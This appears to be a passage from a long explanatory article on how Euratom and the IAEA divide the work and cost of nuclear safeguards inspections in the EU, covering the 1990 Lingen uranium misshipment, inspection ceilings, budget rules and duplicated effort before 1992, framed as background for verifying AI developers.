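# How Euratom and the IAEA share the work and cost of nuclear inspections, and what this implies for AI verification

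## Why European nuclear plants have two sets of inspectors

Two bodies inspect civil nuclear plants in the European Union. The regional body, the Euratom inspectorate, consists of European Commission inspectors who act under the 1957 treaty that created the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). The EU budget funds it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, inspects on behalf of countries worldwide. Both apply safeguards, which are the accounting, inspection and monitoring that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material from its declared or peaceful use. Neither body pays the other, so each covers the cost of the tasks it carries out. States that wanted national, regional and international bodies to check AI developers against agreed rules would also have to decide which body does what.

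Euratom and the IAEA both inspect the fuel plant at Lingen, in north-west Germany. In May 1990 its operator, ANF Lingen, mistakenly flew three boxes of low-enriched uranium, weighing about 147 kg in all, to the United States. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990), staff left a pallet holding the boxes outside, near the store for empty containers, and forgot about it. Three days later an employee preparing a shipment of empty containers removed the radiation labels, and the pallet went by ordinary lorry to Luxembourg airport and from there to Seattle. Nobody noticed until a sister plant in Richland, Washington, ran a routine radiation check on 15 May.

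The Commission treated this as a serious breach and put the plant under outside administration for four months. The plant was also subject to IAEA safeguards. Germany, Euratom and the IAEA are parties to an agreement that applies these safeguards to all nuclear material in peaceful use in the country (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement*, 1973; hereafter the 1973 agreement). German plants face only these two layers of safeguards. Sweden and Finland add a third, a national safeguards authority, according to *The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU* (Södersten, 2019). Lingen is still a fuel-making town. In July 2026, *Moscow-linked nuclear project in Germany gets green light* (Lehner, 2026) reported that the state of Lower Saxony had allowed the French company Framatome to make Russian-designed fuel there.

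### What inspectors do at a plant

Safeguards begin with the operator's records. For each area of the plant, the operator records every batch of nuclear material that arrives, leaves or changes form. The running total is called the book inventory. Inspectors compare these records with shipping papers and the reports the operator has submitted.

Then, usually once a year, the operator measures everything on the site and the inspectors carry out a physical inventory verification. They work from the operator's itemised list. They count and weigh items, take radiation readings from a random selection of them, and send small samples to a laboratory for chemical analysis. The result feeds a simple equation, which the IAEA (2022) gives in its safeguards glossary:

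MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here PB is the physical inventory at the start of the period, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the physical inventory at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for", the difference between what the records show and what is there. It should be zero in a store of sealed, countable items, but it almost never is in a plant that handles powder and pellets, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA expects the closed balance to have an uncertainty of about 0.3 per cent at uranium fuel plants and about 0.5 per cent at plutonium fuel plants. Lingen's annual check in the summer of 1990 left a difference of about 0.1 per cent of the stock, and the Commission took this as a sign that nobody had diverted material.

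A yearly check would be too slow to catch a sudden theft, so inspectors also make shorter visits during the year. How often they need to visit depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take one to three weeks for fresh plutonium compounds and for mixed uranium and plutonium oxide (MOX), and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. A plant making MOX fuel therefore needs far more visits than one like Lingen.

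Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera records movements around it, so inspectors do not have to measure the same material again. In the Lingen case, after the boxes turned up in Richland, an examination of their seals established that nobody could have removed any uranium on the way.

Two units recur in any discussion of inspection effort. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which one cannot rule out the making of a nuclear explosive. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium of lower enrichment. The Lingen boxes held roughly 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifteenth of that last figure. (The Commission did call the shipment significant, but it meant the weight and not the IAEA's unit.)

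The other unit, the person-day of inspection, is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours. Two inspectors on site for three days make six person-days, and a visit of an hour still counts as one. IAEA rules cap routine inspections at 50 person-days a year for a reactor. For a plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the cap grows with the amount of material and never falls below 450. A handful of plants can therefore take up much of an inspectorate's time. Person-days are at best a rough guide to cost, because they leave out travel, laboratory work and inspectors' paperwork at headquarters.

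### What each body has to establish

Article 77 of Euratom's founding treaty requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts ores or nuclear materials from the uses their users have declared, and that the Community keeps any safeguards promises it has made to foreign suppliers or international organisations (EUR-Lex, *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, 2016). These requirements do not forbid weapons, and safeguards do not cover material that is undergoing special processing for defence or is held in a military establishment after that processing.

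France and the Commission disagreed early on about where Euratom inspections should stop. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001) recounts that the Commission asked to inspect every French installation except those actually making weapons. France replied that the exemption covered its entire military fuel cycle, and in 1961 it fought Euratom inspection of military production, including its plutonium plant at Marcoule.

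The Commission has much more freedom with civil operators, and deals with them directly rather than through their governments. Operators must declare the technical features of their plants and keep records for inspection. Inspectors may have access at all times to any place, data or person they need for their work. If someone refuses them entry, the Commission can ask the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. In an emergency the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards.

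It can also punish. The treaty lists four sanctions in order of severity:

- a warning
- the withdrawal of special benefits such as financial or technical help
- up to four months under an outside administrator, whom the Commission and the member state choose together
- the removal of some or all of the operator's nuclear material

The Commission imposed the third sanction on Lingen. It accepted that nobody had acted deliberately, but it found a series of negligent acts and no back-up checks, and it thought a warning too mild. The administrators could read any document and give any instruction to managers or staff, though only on safeguards.

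Other infringement decisions are also about records and declarations. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992) concerned unrecorded transfers at Dounreay in Scotland, which had continued after Euratom inspectors pointed them out. The European Commission (2006) faulted the accounting at Sellafield in England but did not find that any material had gone missing. The European Commission (2021) found that a Portuguese research centre had failed to supply a complete description of its installation on time. This is ordinary regulation, in which poor record-keeping is an offence whether or not anyone intends to build a bomb.

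The IAEA looks for a narrower and more serious problem, the diversion of a state's peaceful nuclear material to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, exclusively to verify that no such diversion occurs. The IAEA must report its conclusion to other governments, and it has no power to fine an operator or take over a plant. If it cannot verify that there has been no diversion, its Board of Governors can report the matter to the IAEA's members and to the United Nations.

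So a pallet that holds a fifteenth of a significant quantity is a serious matter under one mandate and a minor one under the other. But both inspectorates first need to know how much material is in the plant and whether its records are accurate. It would have been cheaper for one of them to find out and tell the other, but in the 1950s and 1960s neither side would agree to that.

### Why the Euratom states wanted their own inspectors

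Euratom had a working inspection system before the IAEA did. Its founders hoped to limit nuclear rivalry between France and West Germany, and needed to persuade the United States that Europe was a safe customer for reactors and fuel. In 1958 the United States signed a cooperation agreement that accepted Euratom's inspections in place of its own. According to Ozga, the American negotiators were convinced that Euratom would break off the talks rather than admit American or IAEA inspectors.

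Ozga, who worked from American government files, finds several reasons why Europeans resisted IAEA inspection. IAEA inspectors could come from any member state, and in 1958 the Euratom official Max Kohnstamm told American officials that this would bring into the heart of Europe neighbours "whom neither of us trust", meaning the Soviet Union and its allies. Jean Monnet, the French diplomat who had campaigned for Euratom, thought it intolerable that Europe should submit to controls when the United States, Canada, Britain and the Soviet Union did not. European industry also feared that inspectors, even those from friendly countries, would learn its commercial secrets.

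The same distrust returned during the NPT negotiations. George Bunn, who led the American side in the informal talks with the Soviet delegation on Article III, recalls in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006) that West Germany and Italy objected to IAEA inspectors because some might be Soviet nationals. He adds that the two governments were also reluctant because they were not sure they wanted to give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons one day. Belgium and the Netherlands were more willing to accept some outside inspection.

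The 1973 agreement addressed some of these worries. It gives Euratom and the member states a say in which inspectors the IAEA sends, requires the IAEA to protect commercial secrets, and lets it study especially sensitive plant designs on Euratom's premises so that the drawings never leave. It could not resolve the complaint about unequal treatment, because the NPT itself obliges only the states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection.

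### The charge of self-inspection

Euratom's system looked to outsiders like a group of states inspecting itself. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first Director General, protested in 1958 that the American deal with Euratom undercut the idea that the IAEA would eventually control all fissionable material. He complained that the United States sorted countries into those it trusted, those it trusted more and those it did not trust at all. American officials worried that Japan and others would ask for the same privilege.

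Outsiders also had no good way to tell whether Euratom's controls worked, and this practical objection seems the hardest to answer. The 1958 agreement entitled the United States to assurance that they did. According to Ozga, when the United States tried to obtain it, Euratom steered the evaluation towards its own headquarters, let the Americans study its techniques but not its records or inspection reports, and refused visits to compare the material in the plants with the books. By 1967 the US Atomic Energy Commission had concluded that it could not judge how effective Euratom's safeguards were. The Soviet Union therefore had no reason to trust a system that Euratom's main ally and supplier could not assess.

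Moscow's chief concern was West Germany. In April, Hughes (1967) reported to the Acting Secretary of State, in *Soviets Continue to Denounce American Interpretation of Nonproliferation Treaty*, that the Soviets wanted Article III to mention the IAEA but not Euratom. According to a history published by the IAEA, the Soviet Union was willing to open its Warsaw Pact allies to IAEA inspection if West Germany was open to it too, though the allies were apparently unhappy about this. The Soviet Union refused inspection of even peaceful plants on its own territory.

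Euratom's defenders had a fair reply to the charge of "self-inspection." A British diplomat in Washington said in 1958 that the countries involved were trustworthy and that the system had plenty of checks built in. Euratom's inspectors worked for a common institution, and France had good reason to want German plants watched closely. The term is therefore a little unfair to what happened inside the Community, where members could reassure one another about their plants. It is still accurate from outside, because a country with no access to Euratom's work learned nothing from it.

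### The compromise, and the countries it covers

The argument held up Article III for years. The first American draft, in August 1965, referred vaguely to IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards", and the next, in 1966, left inspection out. An official at the US arms control agency suggested the analogy that provided a way forward. Euratom's inspectors would be like a company's own bookkeepers, and the IAEA's would be like outside accountants who check from time to time that the bookkeeping is sound.

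Roland Timerbaev of the Soviet delegation supplied the wording that allowed this: states could accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states". Neither delegation had authority to depart from its instructions, so, Bunn writes, each sent the joint text home as the other side's draft. By October 1967 the American ambassador Robert Schaetzel was recommending it to the Euratom Commission. In his aide-memoire (Schaetzel, 1967, *Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*), he said the draft would let the Euratom countries without nuclear weapons negotiate with the IAEA as a group.

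All the Euratom members except France signed the NPT, but they put off ratifying it until the IAEA had settled on inspection standards they could accept. The resulting 1973 agreement took effect in 1977. It requires the IAEA to take due account of how effective Euratom's system is, but also to verify Euratom's findings, in part through its own measurements. The agreement leaves the amount of checking largely to a Protocol on cooperation and to later arrangements, and the two inspectorates argued about it for decades.

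The original parties, besides Euratom and the IAEA, were Belgium, Denmark, West Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. States without nuclear weapons that later became Community members could join the agreement through an accession clause. Euratom has the same members as the EU, so the agreement now covers every EU member except France.

France is a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT and has a separate agreement with Euratom and the IAEA, as Britain did until it left Euratom. Under this type of agreement, which the IAEA calls a voluntary offer, the state lists eligible facilities and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. Euratom inspects civil material in France just as it does in Germany, but the IAEA inspects only the French plants it selects from the list.

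## Who pays and who inspects under the 1973 agreement

The 1973 agreement deals with money in one short article, Article 15. It opens with the basic rule that the IAEA, the Community (Euratom as a legal body) and the member states "will bear the expenses incurred by each of them" in carrying out their own responsibilities. Who pays for a task therefore depends on who is responsible for it.

The Community does most of the bookkeeping. It collects reports from operators, keeps central accounts, and sends the IAEA a monthly record of changes in the stock of nuclear material. It also supplies technical descriptions of the plants and runs its own inspections. The IAEA pays for its inspectors, instruments and seals, for the analysis of its samples, and for keeping a single inventory of all the material under the agreement. The states' smaller role is to issue visas to IAEA inspectors, grant them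 legal immunities and help them obtain local services.

Article 15 makes an exception for extraordinary expenses. If a specific IAEA request causes such expenses for the Community, a state or a person under a state's jurisdiction, which would include a plant operator, the IAEA reimburses them only if it agreed to do so in advance. Without that agreement, an operator that shuts down a production line at an inspector's request has no claim under this clause. The agreement's list of definitions does not include "extraordinary".

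The IAEA pays for any additional measuring or sampling that its inspectors request, even without prior agreement. It is less clear who pays for production that an operator loses during this work, because the clause covers the cost of measuring and sampling, and lost production looks more like an extraordinary expense.

Neither exception covers an operator's ordinary costs, such as staff time spent escorting inspectors or lost production while a plant is shut for its yearly stocktaking. The operator pays these unless a government chooses to help.

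Under the agreement, each inspectorate pays for its own work. There is no common fund, fee per inspection or year-end balancing payment. If Euratom inspectors weigh a drum of powder and IAEA inspectors then weigh it again, the EU budget pays for the first weighing and the IAEA pays for the second. Deciding who does a task therefore also decides who pays for it, and the two inspectorates have argued far more about tasks than about money.

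This rule costs little to administer because nobody has to put a price on an inspection. Its weakness is that neither body bears the costs it creates for the other. For example, Article 69 requires the Community to amplify or clarify any report at the IAEA's request, so far as this is relevant to safeguards. The IAEA spends very little on making a request, while the Community has to do the work of answering it.

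### Limits on the IAEA's inspections

The agreement sets no prices, so it has to control costs by limiting the work. Article 4 requires all parties to avoid "unnecessary duplication of safeguards activities", and Article 78 keeps the number, intensity and duration of routine IAEA inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. But the IAEA must also take its own measurements, so some duplication is necessary, and the agreement does not define how much.

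The agreement is more precise about the maximum the IAEA may do. The ceilings depend on a unit called the effective kilogram, which weights material by how useful it would be for a weapon. For plutonium, it is the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, it is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment. A tonne of uranium enriched to 4 per cent therefore counts as 1,000 × 0.04², or 1.6 effective kilograms, while a tonne of plutonium counts as 1,000.

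Article 79 allows the IAEA one routine inspection a year where neither the stock nor the annual throughput exceeds five effective kilograms. Above that level, Article 80 applies. Its three formulas use E, the stock or the annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. The agreement counts 300 person-days as one year of inspection.

| Type of facility | Ceiling, in person-days a year | Example | Result |
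|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 300 ÷ 6 | Any size | 50 |
| Plant with plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent | 30 × √E, and never below 450 | E = 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × E | E = 800 | 420 |

A power reactor that holds 80 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 per cent has 128 effective kilograms of fuel, so Article 80 applies and the ceiling is 50 person-days. The ceiling would be the same for a reactor with twice as much fuel. Two inspectors could reach it in 25 days on site.

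Suppose a plant ships 2,500 kg of plutonium a year in MOX fuel and keeps a smaller amount in stock. E is the larger figure, 2,500. Its square root is 50, so the plant's ceiling is 30 times 50, or 1,500 person-days, the same as for 30 reactors. Because the formula uses a square root, a plant four times as large would have a ceiling only twice as high. Every plant of this type below 225 effective kilograms has the minimum ceiling of 450 person-days.

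The last row could describe a plant that makes low-enriched fuel, such as Lingen. An output of 500 tonnes a year at 4 per cent enrichment equals 800 effective kilograms, which gives a ceiling of 420 person-days. The uranium weighs 200 times as much as the plutonium in the previous example, but the ceiling is less than a third as high.

These limits apply only to the IAEA's routine inspections. If the IAEA finds its information inadequate, it can make additional special inspections after consulting the Community. Euratom's inspectors work under their own treaty.

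The IAEA should normally carry out fewer inspections than the ceiling allows, and Article 81 lists the criteria for deciding how many. Some are physical, such as whether the material is loose powder or a set of countable items. Others concern the quality of Euratom's work: whether its safeguards are independent of the operators, whether its reports arrive promptly and agree with the IAEA's own findings, and how much material remains unaccounted for.

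So the better Euratom does its job, the less the IAEA needs to spend. Euratom is not paid for this, but if the rule works, it benefits because fewer inspectors visit European operators. If the Community thinks the IAEA is concentrating its inspections too heavily on particular plants, Article 82 entitles it to a consultation, but not to a reduction in inspections.

### How the Protocol divides the work

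The Protocol attached to the agreement turns these principles into procedures. Its Article 11 requires the IAEA to take account of Euratom's inspection effort when it decides how often, how long and how closely to inspect each plant. Euratom first sends the IAEA its proposed inspection methods and estimates of the effort involved. The two bodies then agree how much each will do and record the figures in detailed arrangements for each plant.

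Under Article 13, those agreed estimates become the maximum inspection effort at the plant in normal operation, a second ceiling below the one in Article 80. This ceiling applies only while the Community supplies valid information and reports, follows the coordination rules, and carries out its agreed share of inspections. If the Commission cut its inspections at a plant, the IAEA would no longer have to respect the agreed maximum there and could argue for doing more at its own expense. A European budget cut could therefore increase the IAEA's costs.

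No equivalent condition protects Euratom. If the IAEA ran short of money and cancelled visits, the Protocol would not oblige Euratom to replace them, and Article 15 would not allow the IAEA to bill Euratom. The Commission would still have to carry out its duties under the Euratom Treaty.

Under Article 14, the IAEA inspects at the same time as Euratom, and its inspectors attend some of Euratom's inspections. They must rely on observing Euratom's inspectors whenever that is enough to achieve their purpose. They can carry out their own checks if the detailed arrangements already provide for them. They can also add a check during an inspection if it is essential and urgent, nobody could have foreseen the need for it, and the inspection would otherwise fail in its purpose.

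Observation brings limited savings. Person-days count access to the plant, so an IAEA inspector who watches a Euratom inspector weigh a drum uses as many as one who does the weighing. The IAEA may need fewer instruments, and the operator has to bring out the drum only once, but both inspectorates still send an inspector, and the IAEA still pays for its inspector's salary and travel. The two inspectorates replaced this arrangement in 1992.

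The rules on paperwork and samples are a more promising way to save money. Euratom sends the IAEA an advance list of the items it plans to check, so that the IAEA can decide on statistical grounds whether to attend. Under Article 21, Euratom gives the IAEA its working papers for every inspection that IAEA inspectors attended and its inspection reports for all the others, so the IAEA gets some information even from inspections on which it spent no money.

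Under Article 22, Euratom and the IAEA take their samples from the same randomly selected batches at the same time, so the operator opens each container once. The IAEA may sample independently if the detailed arrangements provide for it and doing so would help keep its own inspection effort low. Each body pays to have its own samples analysed.

A Liaison Committee, with members from the Community and the IAEA, deals with problems. It meets at least once a year to review the arrangements and the agreed estimates, and more often at a lower level to discuss individual plants. If the IAEA believes that the Community has not met the conditions for an agreed maximum, the committee must meet as soon as possible, but it can only propose a solution, such as a new estimate.

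Behind the committee stands arbitration. Any party can take an unresolved dispute about the agreement to a tribunal of five, whose decisions bind everyone. The European side and the IAEA choose two members each, and those four choose the chair. A quarrel over reimbursement under Article 15 could go there. (Findings by the IAEA's Board that it cannot verify the absence of diversion are excluded.)

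### Where the IAEA's money comes from

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts the IAEA's planned regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million. Of this, €171.4 million is for the running costs of nuclear verification and €1 million is for capital investment in it. These two sums cover safeguards worldwide. The budget groups the work by operating division and type of safeguards agreement, and has no separate line for plants in the EU.

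The money pays mainly for people. Salaries and benefits take 74 per cent of the whole organisation's operating budget, and travel takes 4 per cent. John Carlson and John Tilemann of the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network put the number of inspectors at about 800 and the number of verification activities in the field at almost 3,000 a year in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (The Korea Times, September 2026). The 800 may include analysts and technicians who support the inspectors.

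Member states supply nearly all of the regular budget through compulsory contributions. The starting point is the scale by which the UN shares out its own costs, which the UN General Assembly means to reflect each country's capacity to pay. The IAEA then adjusts it, as it explains in *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). The largest contributor, the United States, pays a base rate of 25 per cent at the IAEA against 22 per cent at the UN. The 21 members on the UN's minimum rate of 0.001 per cent stay there. For everyone else the IAEA multiplies the UN rate by a coefficient:

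(100 − 25.021) ÷ (99.965 − 22.021) = 74.979 ÷ 77.944 ≈ 0.962

The numerator is the share of the IAEA budget left after the United States and the 21 smallest contributors have paid. The denominator is the combined UN rate of all the other members. A country with a UN rate of 1 per cent therefore has an IAEA base rate of about 0.96 per cent.

For decades the IAEA also "shielded" many of its members from part of the safeguards bill, but it has been phasing this out since 2006. Three of the four groups of shielded states now pay their full base rate, and the fourth pays 88 per cent of it in 2026. To make up the difference, 32 unshielded states pay more than their base rate. On the 2026 safeguards bill of €172.4 million, a state with a base rate of 0.96 per cent would owe about €1.66 million at the full base rate, or €1.46 million if it belonged to the fourth group. The unshielded states would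 cover the remaining €200,000.

A country's contribution thus depends on its means, not on how many nuclear plants it has. Austria has no nuclear power stations but still helps pay for inspections of Belgium's. A country also does not pay more if the IAEA inspects it more closely, which removes one motive for resisting inspections.

The IAEA recovers a little money under safeguards agreements, about €1.5 million in 2026, but Article 15 has no provision for recovering money from Europe. The only reimbursement it allows is from the IAEA to the Community, the states and people under their jurisdiction.

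Compulsory contributions do not cover everything the IAEA wants to do. Its 2026 plans for verification include a further €40.2 million in running costs and €11.1 million in capital spending that are not funded by the regular budget and would have to come from voluntary government contributions. This is 23 per cent of the €223.7 million the IAEA would like to spend on verification.

Carlson and Tilemann argue in The Korea Times that voluntary contributions can give donors too much influence over the organisation's priorities. The worry seems reasonable for an inspectorate whose largest donors also have strong views about which countries deserve attention. The alternative has been to go without the money, because governments have been unwilling to raise their compulsory contributions.

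For 2026 and 2027, the IAEA's member states agreed on "zero nominal growth", which means the budget stays the same in euros even if prices rise. The IAEA had proposed an increase of 3.8 per cent a year to keep up with prices, and it puts the loss at €51 million over the two years. In a statement on the 2027 budget, the EU (2026) called such budgets real cuts that would not be sustainable over time. It expected safeguards to need more money because the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities keep growing, but it supported the budget "in the spirit of consensus".

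The pressure affects how the IAEA plans inspections. The agency has been revising its inspection plans country by country, and it reported in *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) that almost all the states concerned would receive the same number of visits or fewer, on average. It noted that this was consistent with the need to stay within existing resources.

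### Late payment

The IAEA does not always receive all of its agreed budget. The EU (2026) told the IAEA's budget committee in May that members still owed €124.2 million in regular contributions, and called the increase "significant and unprecedented". The EU described this sum as nearly a third of the 2025 assessment, but it is about 28 per cent of the €439 million that the IAEA planned to collect from members that year.

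The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the IAEA's annual budget, and according to The Korea Times column both have increasingly paid late. In June 2026 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, reported that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. The only penalty for non-payment is the loss of voting rights, which applies only to members more than two years behind. A large contributor can therefore pay many months late every year without losing its vote.

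The IAEA has a reserve, the Working Capital Fund, to help cover such gaps. EU governments support raising the fund to a twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million. A fund of that size would cover less than a third of the arrears reported in May.

Late payment by the United States or China can affect inspections in Germany or Spain because the IAEA pays its share of them from the same budget as its inspections everywhere else. The agreement does not require the Commission to lend the IAEA money, and it gives the IAEA no right to ask the Commission to pay for inspectors the IAEA can no longer afford to send.

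The Commission gives the IAEA some voluntary technical support outside the agreement. The Commission and 13 national governments supplied experts to help the IAEA work out how long a state would need to complete each route to a bomb. This support does not change who pays for an inspection at a European plant.

### Where Euratom's money comes from

The Euratom inspectorate is funded more simply, from the EU budget. Its inspectors are Commission officials, so their salaries count as Commission staff costs. A separate budget line for nuclear safeguards covers their travel, instruments, seals and laboratory work. That line understates what the inspectorate costs because it leaves out most of the staff costs.

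Unlike the EU's safeguards line, the IAEA's budget counts the salaries of safeguards staff as part of verification. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the IAEA's €171.4 million covers the full cost of a worldwide inspectorate, while the EU's line covers only part of the cost of a regional one.

Most of the EU budget comes from national contributions, which are largely proportional to national income. The rest comes from customs duties and other revenue. As at the IAEA, a country's share does not depend on how many plants it has or how often inspectors visit them. The EU's governments and Parliament set the budget each year, and IAEA members outside the EU have no say in it.

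The Euratom inspectorate therefore avoids the IAEA's problem with arrears, but it competes with the Commission's other work for posts and money. Its minimum workload is also harder to cut, because the Commission's duties under Article 77 of the Euratom Treaty remain even where the IAEA has already checked the same plant.

### Two bills for the same taxpayers

European taxpayers pay for both inspectorates. German taxpayers fund Euratom through Germany's payments to the EU, and they fund the IAEA through Germany's direct contribution to the agency. French taxpayers also fund both, although the 1973 agreement does not cover France.

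By a rough estimate, the 27 EU states account for about 22 per cent of the UN scale, and so for about 21 per cent of the IAEA's compulsory contributions. This makes their share of the 2026 safeguards bill about €37 million. The wealthier ones pay slightly more than this estimate, because they make up for the relief that shielded states still receive. Taxpayers outside the EU pay the other 79 per cent or so, and they pay almost nothing towards Euratom.

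The choice of inspectorate for a task therefore strongly affects who pays for it. Suppose the two bodies move a task costing €100,000 a year from the IAEA to Euratom. The EU budget would then pay the whole €100,000. If the IAEA reduced its members' contributions by the same amount, EU governments would save about €21,000, and the United States, China, Japan and others would save the remaining €79,000. Total spending on inspections would stay the same, but EU taxpayers would pay more of it. Moving a task from Euratom to the IAEA would have the opposite effect.

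On financial grounds alone, EU governments should want the IAEA to do more of the inspection work in Europe, and other governments should want Euratom to do it. Judging by the history of the agreement, though, several European governments cared more about limiting the involvement of IAEA inspectors than about the cost of having their own.

The example also overstates refunds. When the IAEA finds savings, it usually spends them on something else. In its budget for 2026 and 2027, it identifies €4.4 million in efficiencies and plans to reinvest all of it. If the IAEA needs fewer person-days at German reactors, it can send the inspectors to another country or spend the money on equipment, and the German government's contribution stays the same.

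If the IAEA took over a task from Euratom while its budget was frozen, it would have no extra income to pay for the work, at least until its members agreed to a larger budget. It would have to find the person-days by doing less elsewhere, possibly in a country with no regional inspectorate to make up the difference.

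## How inspections were duplicated before 1992

In 1990 and 1991 the IAEA spent about 3,000 person-days a year at plants in the Euratom states without nuclear weapons, according to *Safeguards in the European Union*, a paper by two IAEA officials (Thorstensen and Chitumbo, 1995). Euratom inspectors were checking the same plants, often in the same room at the same time. The paper describes two working arrangements, which depended on the type of plant. Under the observation regime, IAEA inspectors watched Euratom inspectors at work. In joint teams, inspectors from both bodies carried out the inspection together.

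### Watching Euratom inspectors at work

The observation regime implemented the Protocol's rule that the IAEA should rely on observing Euratom's inspections whenever that was enough. It applied at less sensitive plants, including those making fuel from low-enriched uranium (LEU).

At the yearly inventory check of a low-enriched uranium (LEU) plant, the operator's staff would bring out a drum of powder. A Euratom inspector would weigh it and take a radiation reading while an IAEA inspector watched and noted the result. The Protocol set the rules for the advance lists, joint sampling and working papers.

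The IAEA inspector mostly saw what Euratom chose to check, when Euratom chose to check it. For example, if Euratom spread a job over five days, an IAEA inspector who had to see the whole job spent five person-days on it, even if the IAEA could have learned what it needed in two. The IAEA could skip some visits, but then it had only Euratom's report of what happened there.

### Joint teams at the sensitive plants

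The Community's governments approved joint Euratom-IAEA inspection teams in September 1977, a few months after the 1973 agreement took effect. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements" Supplementing the Agreement* (1979) sets out the rules for these teams, because Britain's separate safeguards agreement adopted them. Joint teams worked at plants that enriched uranium, reprocessed spent fuel, or used significant quantities of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The two bodies could agree to add other plants.

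A joint team had no leader. Its inspection ran like this:

1. The two bodies drew up a sampling plan together.
2. The team divided the tasks among its members. Any member could do a job that needed one inspector. If a job needed more than one, inspectors from both bodies had to be present.
3. The team recorded its results as far as possible on one set of working papers, checked them, and gave each body an identical copy.
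4. Each body could have its own samples analysed. The team was supposed to use a single seal on each container, but until the two bodies had a seal that both accepted, each could apply its own.
5. If the team needed something from the operator, the Euratom inspector normally asked for it. The IAEA inspector could go along if the IAEA thought this necessary.

The rule on one-inspector jobs could have saved a lot of work. The Commission's planning figures suggest that it often did not. They include a model MOX plant that processes 300 kg of plutonium a year:

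| Task at the model MOX plant | Euratom, days a year | IAEA, days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving 25 deliveries of plutonium | 25 | 25 |
| Taking radiation measurements | 80 | 80 |
| Preparing samples for shipment | 50 | 50 |
| Checking seals and cameras | 50 | 50 |
| Examining records | 40 | 40 |
| Two physical inventories | 40 | 30 |
| Two clean-outs of the plant | 20 | 0 |
| Six other tasks | 225 | 225 |
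| Total | 530 | 500 |

When the two bodies spend equal numbers of days on inspections, they may be duplicating work or taking turns. In the Commission's example of a store for fast-reactor fuel, each body spends 75 days a year on 150 deliveries, which is consistent with one inspector attending each delivery. At the MOX plant, each has 25 days for 25 deliveries, enough for both to attend every one. Likewise, at a model reprocessing plant, each has 350 days for 350 measurements of incoming material.

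These plans also allotted inspection time generously. The formula in the 1973 agreement sets a ceiling of 30 × √300, or about 520 person-days, for the model MOX plant, and the plan used 500. Of these, a round 100 were for inspections at additional points in the plant. The Commission noted that this figure was "not based on calculations" or on the characteristics of the plants in question.

Joint teams tied IAEA inspectors to Euratom's timetable even more closely than observation did. Neither body could do a two-person job alone, so the IAEA had to send an inspector whenever the team scheduled such a job. An IAEA inspector who wanted to change the plan on the day would normally have to ask the operator through a Euratom colleague.

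### Half the effort at three plants

Fuel fabrication plants took up 60 per cent of the two bodies' inspection effort under the 1973 agreement, although there were very few of them. Thorstensen and Chitumbo list 129 facilities covered by the arrangements agreed in 1992, excluding 128 minor locations, and only seven of the 129 made LEU or MOX fuel.

The IAEA used about 650 person-days a year at one MOX plant and about 400 at another, both inspected by joint teams, and 450 at one LEU plant under the observation regime. These three plants accounted for about half of the IAEA's 3,000 person-days.

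The 650 person-days at one plant equal almost three IAEA inspectors on site every working day, assuming 220 working days a year. Inspectors there followed a scheme called "follow-up and balancing of mixes", which Thorstensen and Chitumbo describe as manpower-intensive. At the plant with about 400 person-days, inspectors were present continuously.

Some of this effort had a technical reason. Boermans and Rota (1980), in *International Safeguards Verification Capabilities and Constraints in LEU Fabrication Plant*, wrote that no instrument could yet directly measure the whole content of a finished fuel assembly, so inspectors had to establish it indirectly. The results mattered again years later, when a reprocessing plant dissolved the spent fuel and needed figures for its original content. Boermans worked for the fuel manufacturer FBFC and Rota for Euratom, so on this point an operator and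 an inspectorate agreed.

That explains why fuel plants needed more inspection than reactors, but not why both bodies had to supply so much of it. The duplication seems hardest to defend at the LEU plant. Its material would take months to turn into bomb parts, yet the IAEA had enough person-days there for two inspectors on every working day. Under the 1973 formula, 450 person-days is the ceiling for a plant making about 550 tonnes of fuel a year at 4 per cent enrichment.

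Thorstensen and Chitumbo call the three plants "extreme cases", though they also say that the effort there was much higher than necessary. They were defending the newer arrangements, so they had reason to choose striking examples. Judging roughly from their 1995 list, the IAEA's effort outside these three plants averaged only about a dozen person-days per facility.

The 3,000 person-days also leave out Euratom's inspectors. Under the deal the two bodies negotiated, Euratom was to spend more person-days than the IAEA at every plant, according to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*. If that still held in 1990, the combined total was above 6,000. Euratom also spent almost 2,500 days on verification in Britain in 1992, according to a ministerial answer in *Nuclear Safety*, part of Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Those days are additional to the combined total because Britain had nuclear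 weapons and its own agreement.

### Samples, cameras and training

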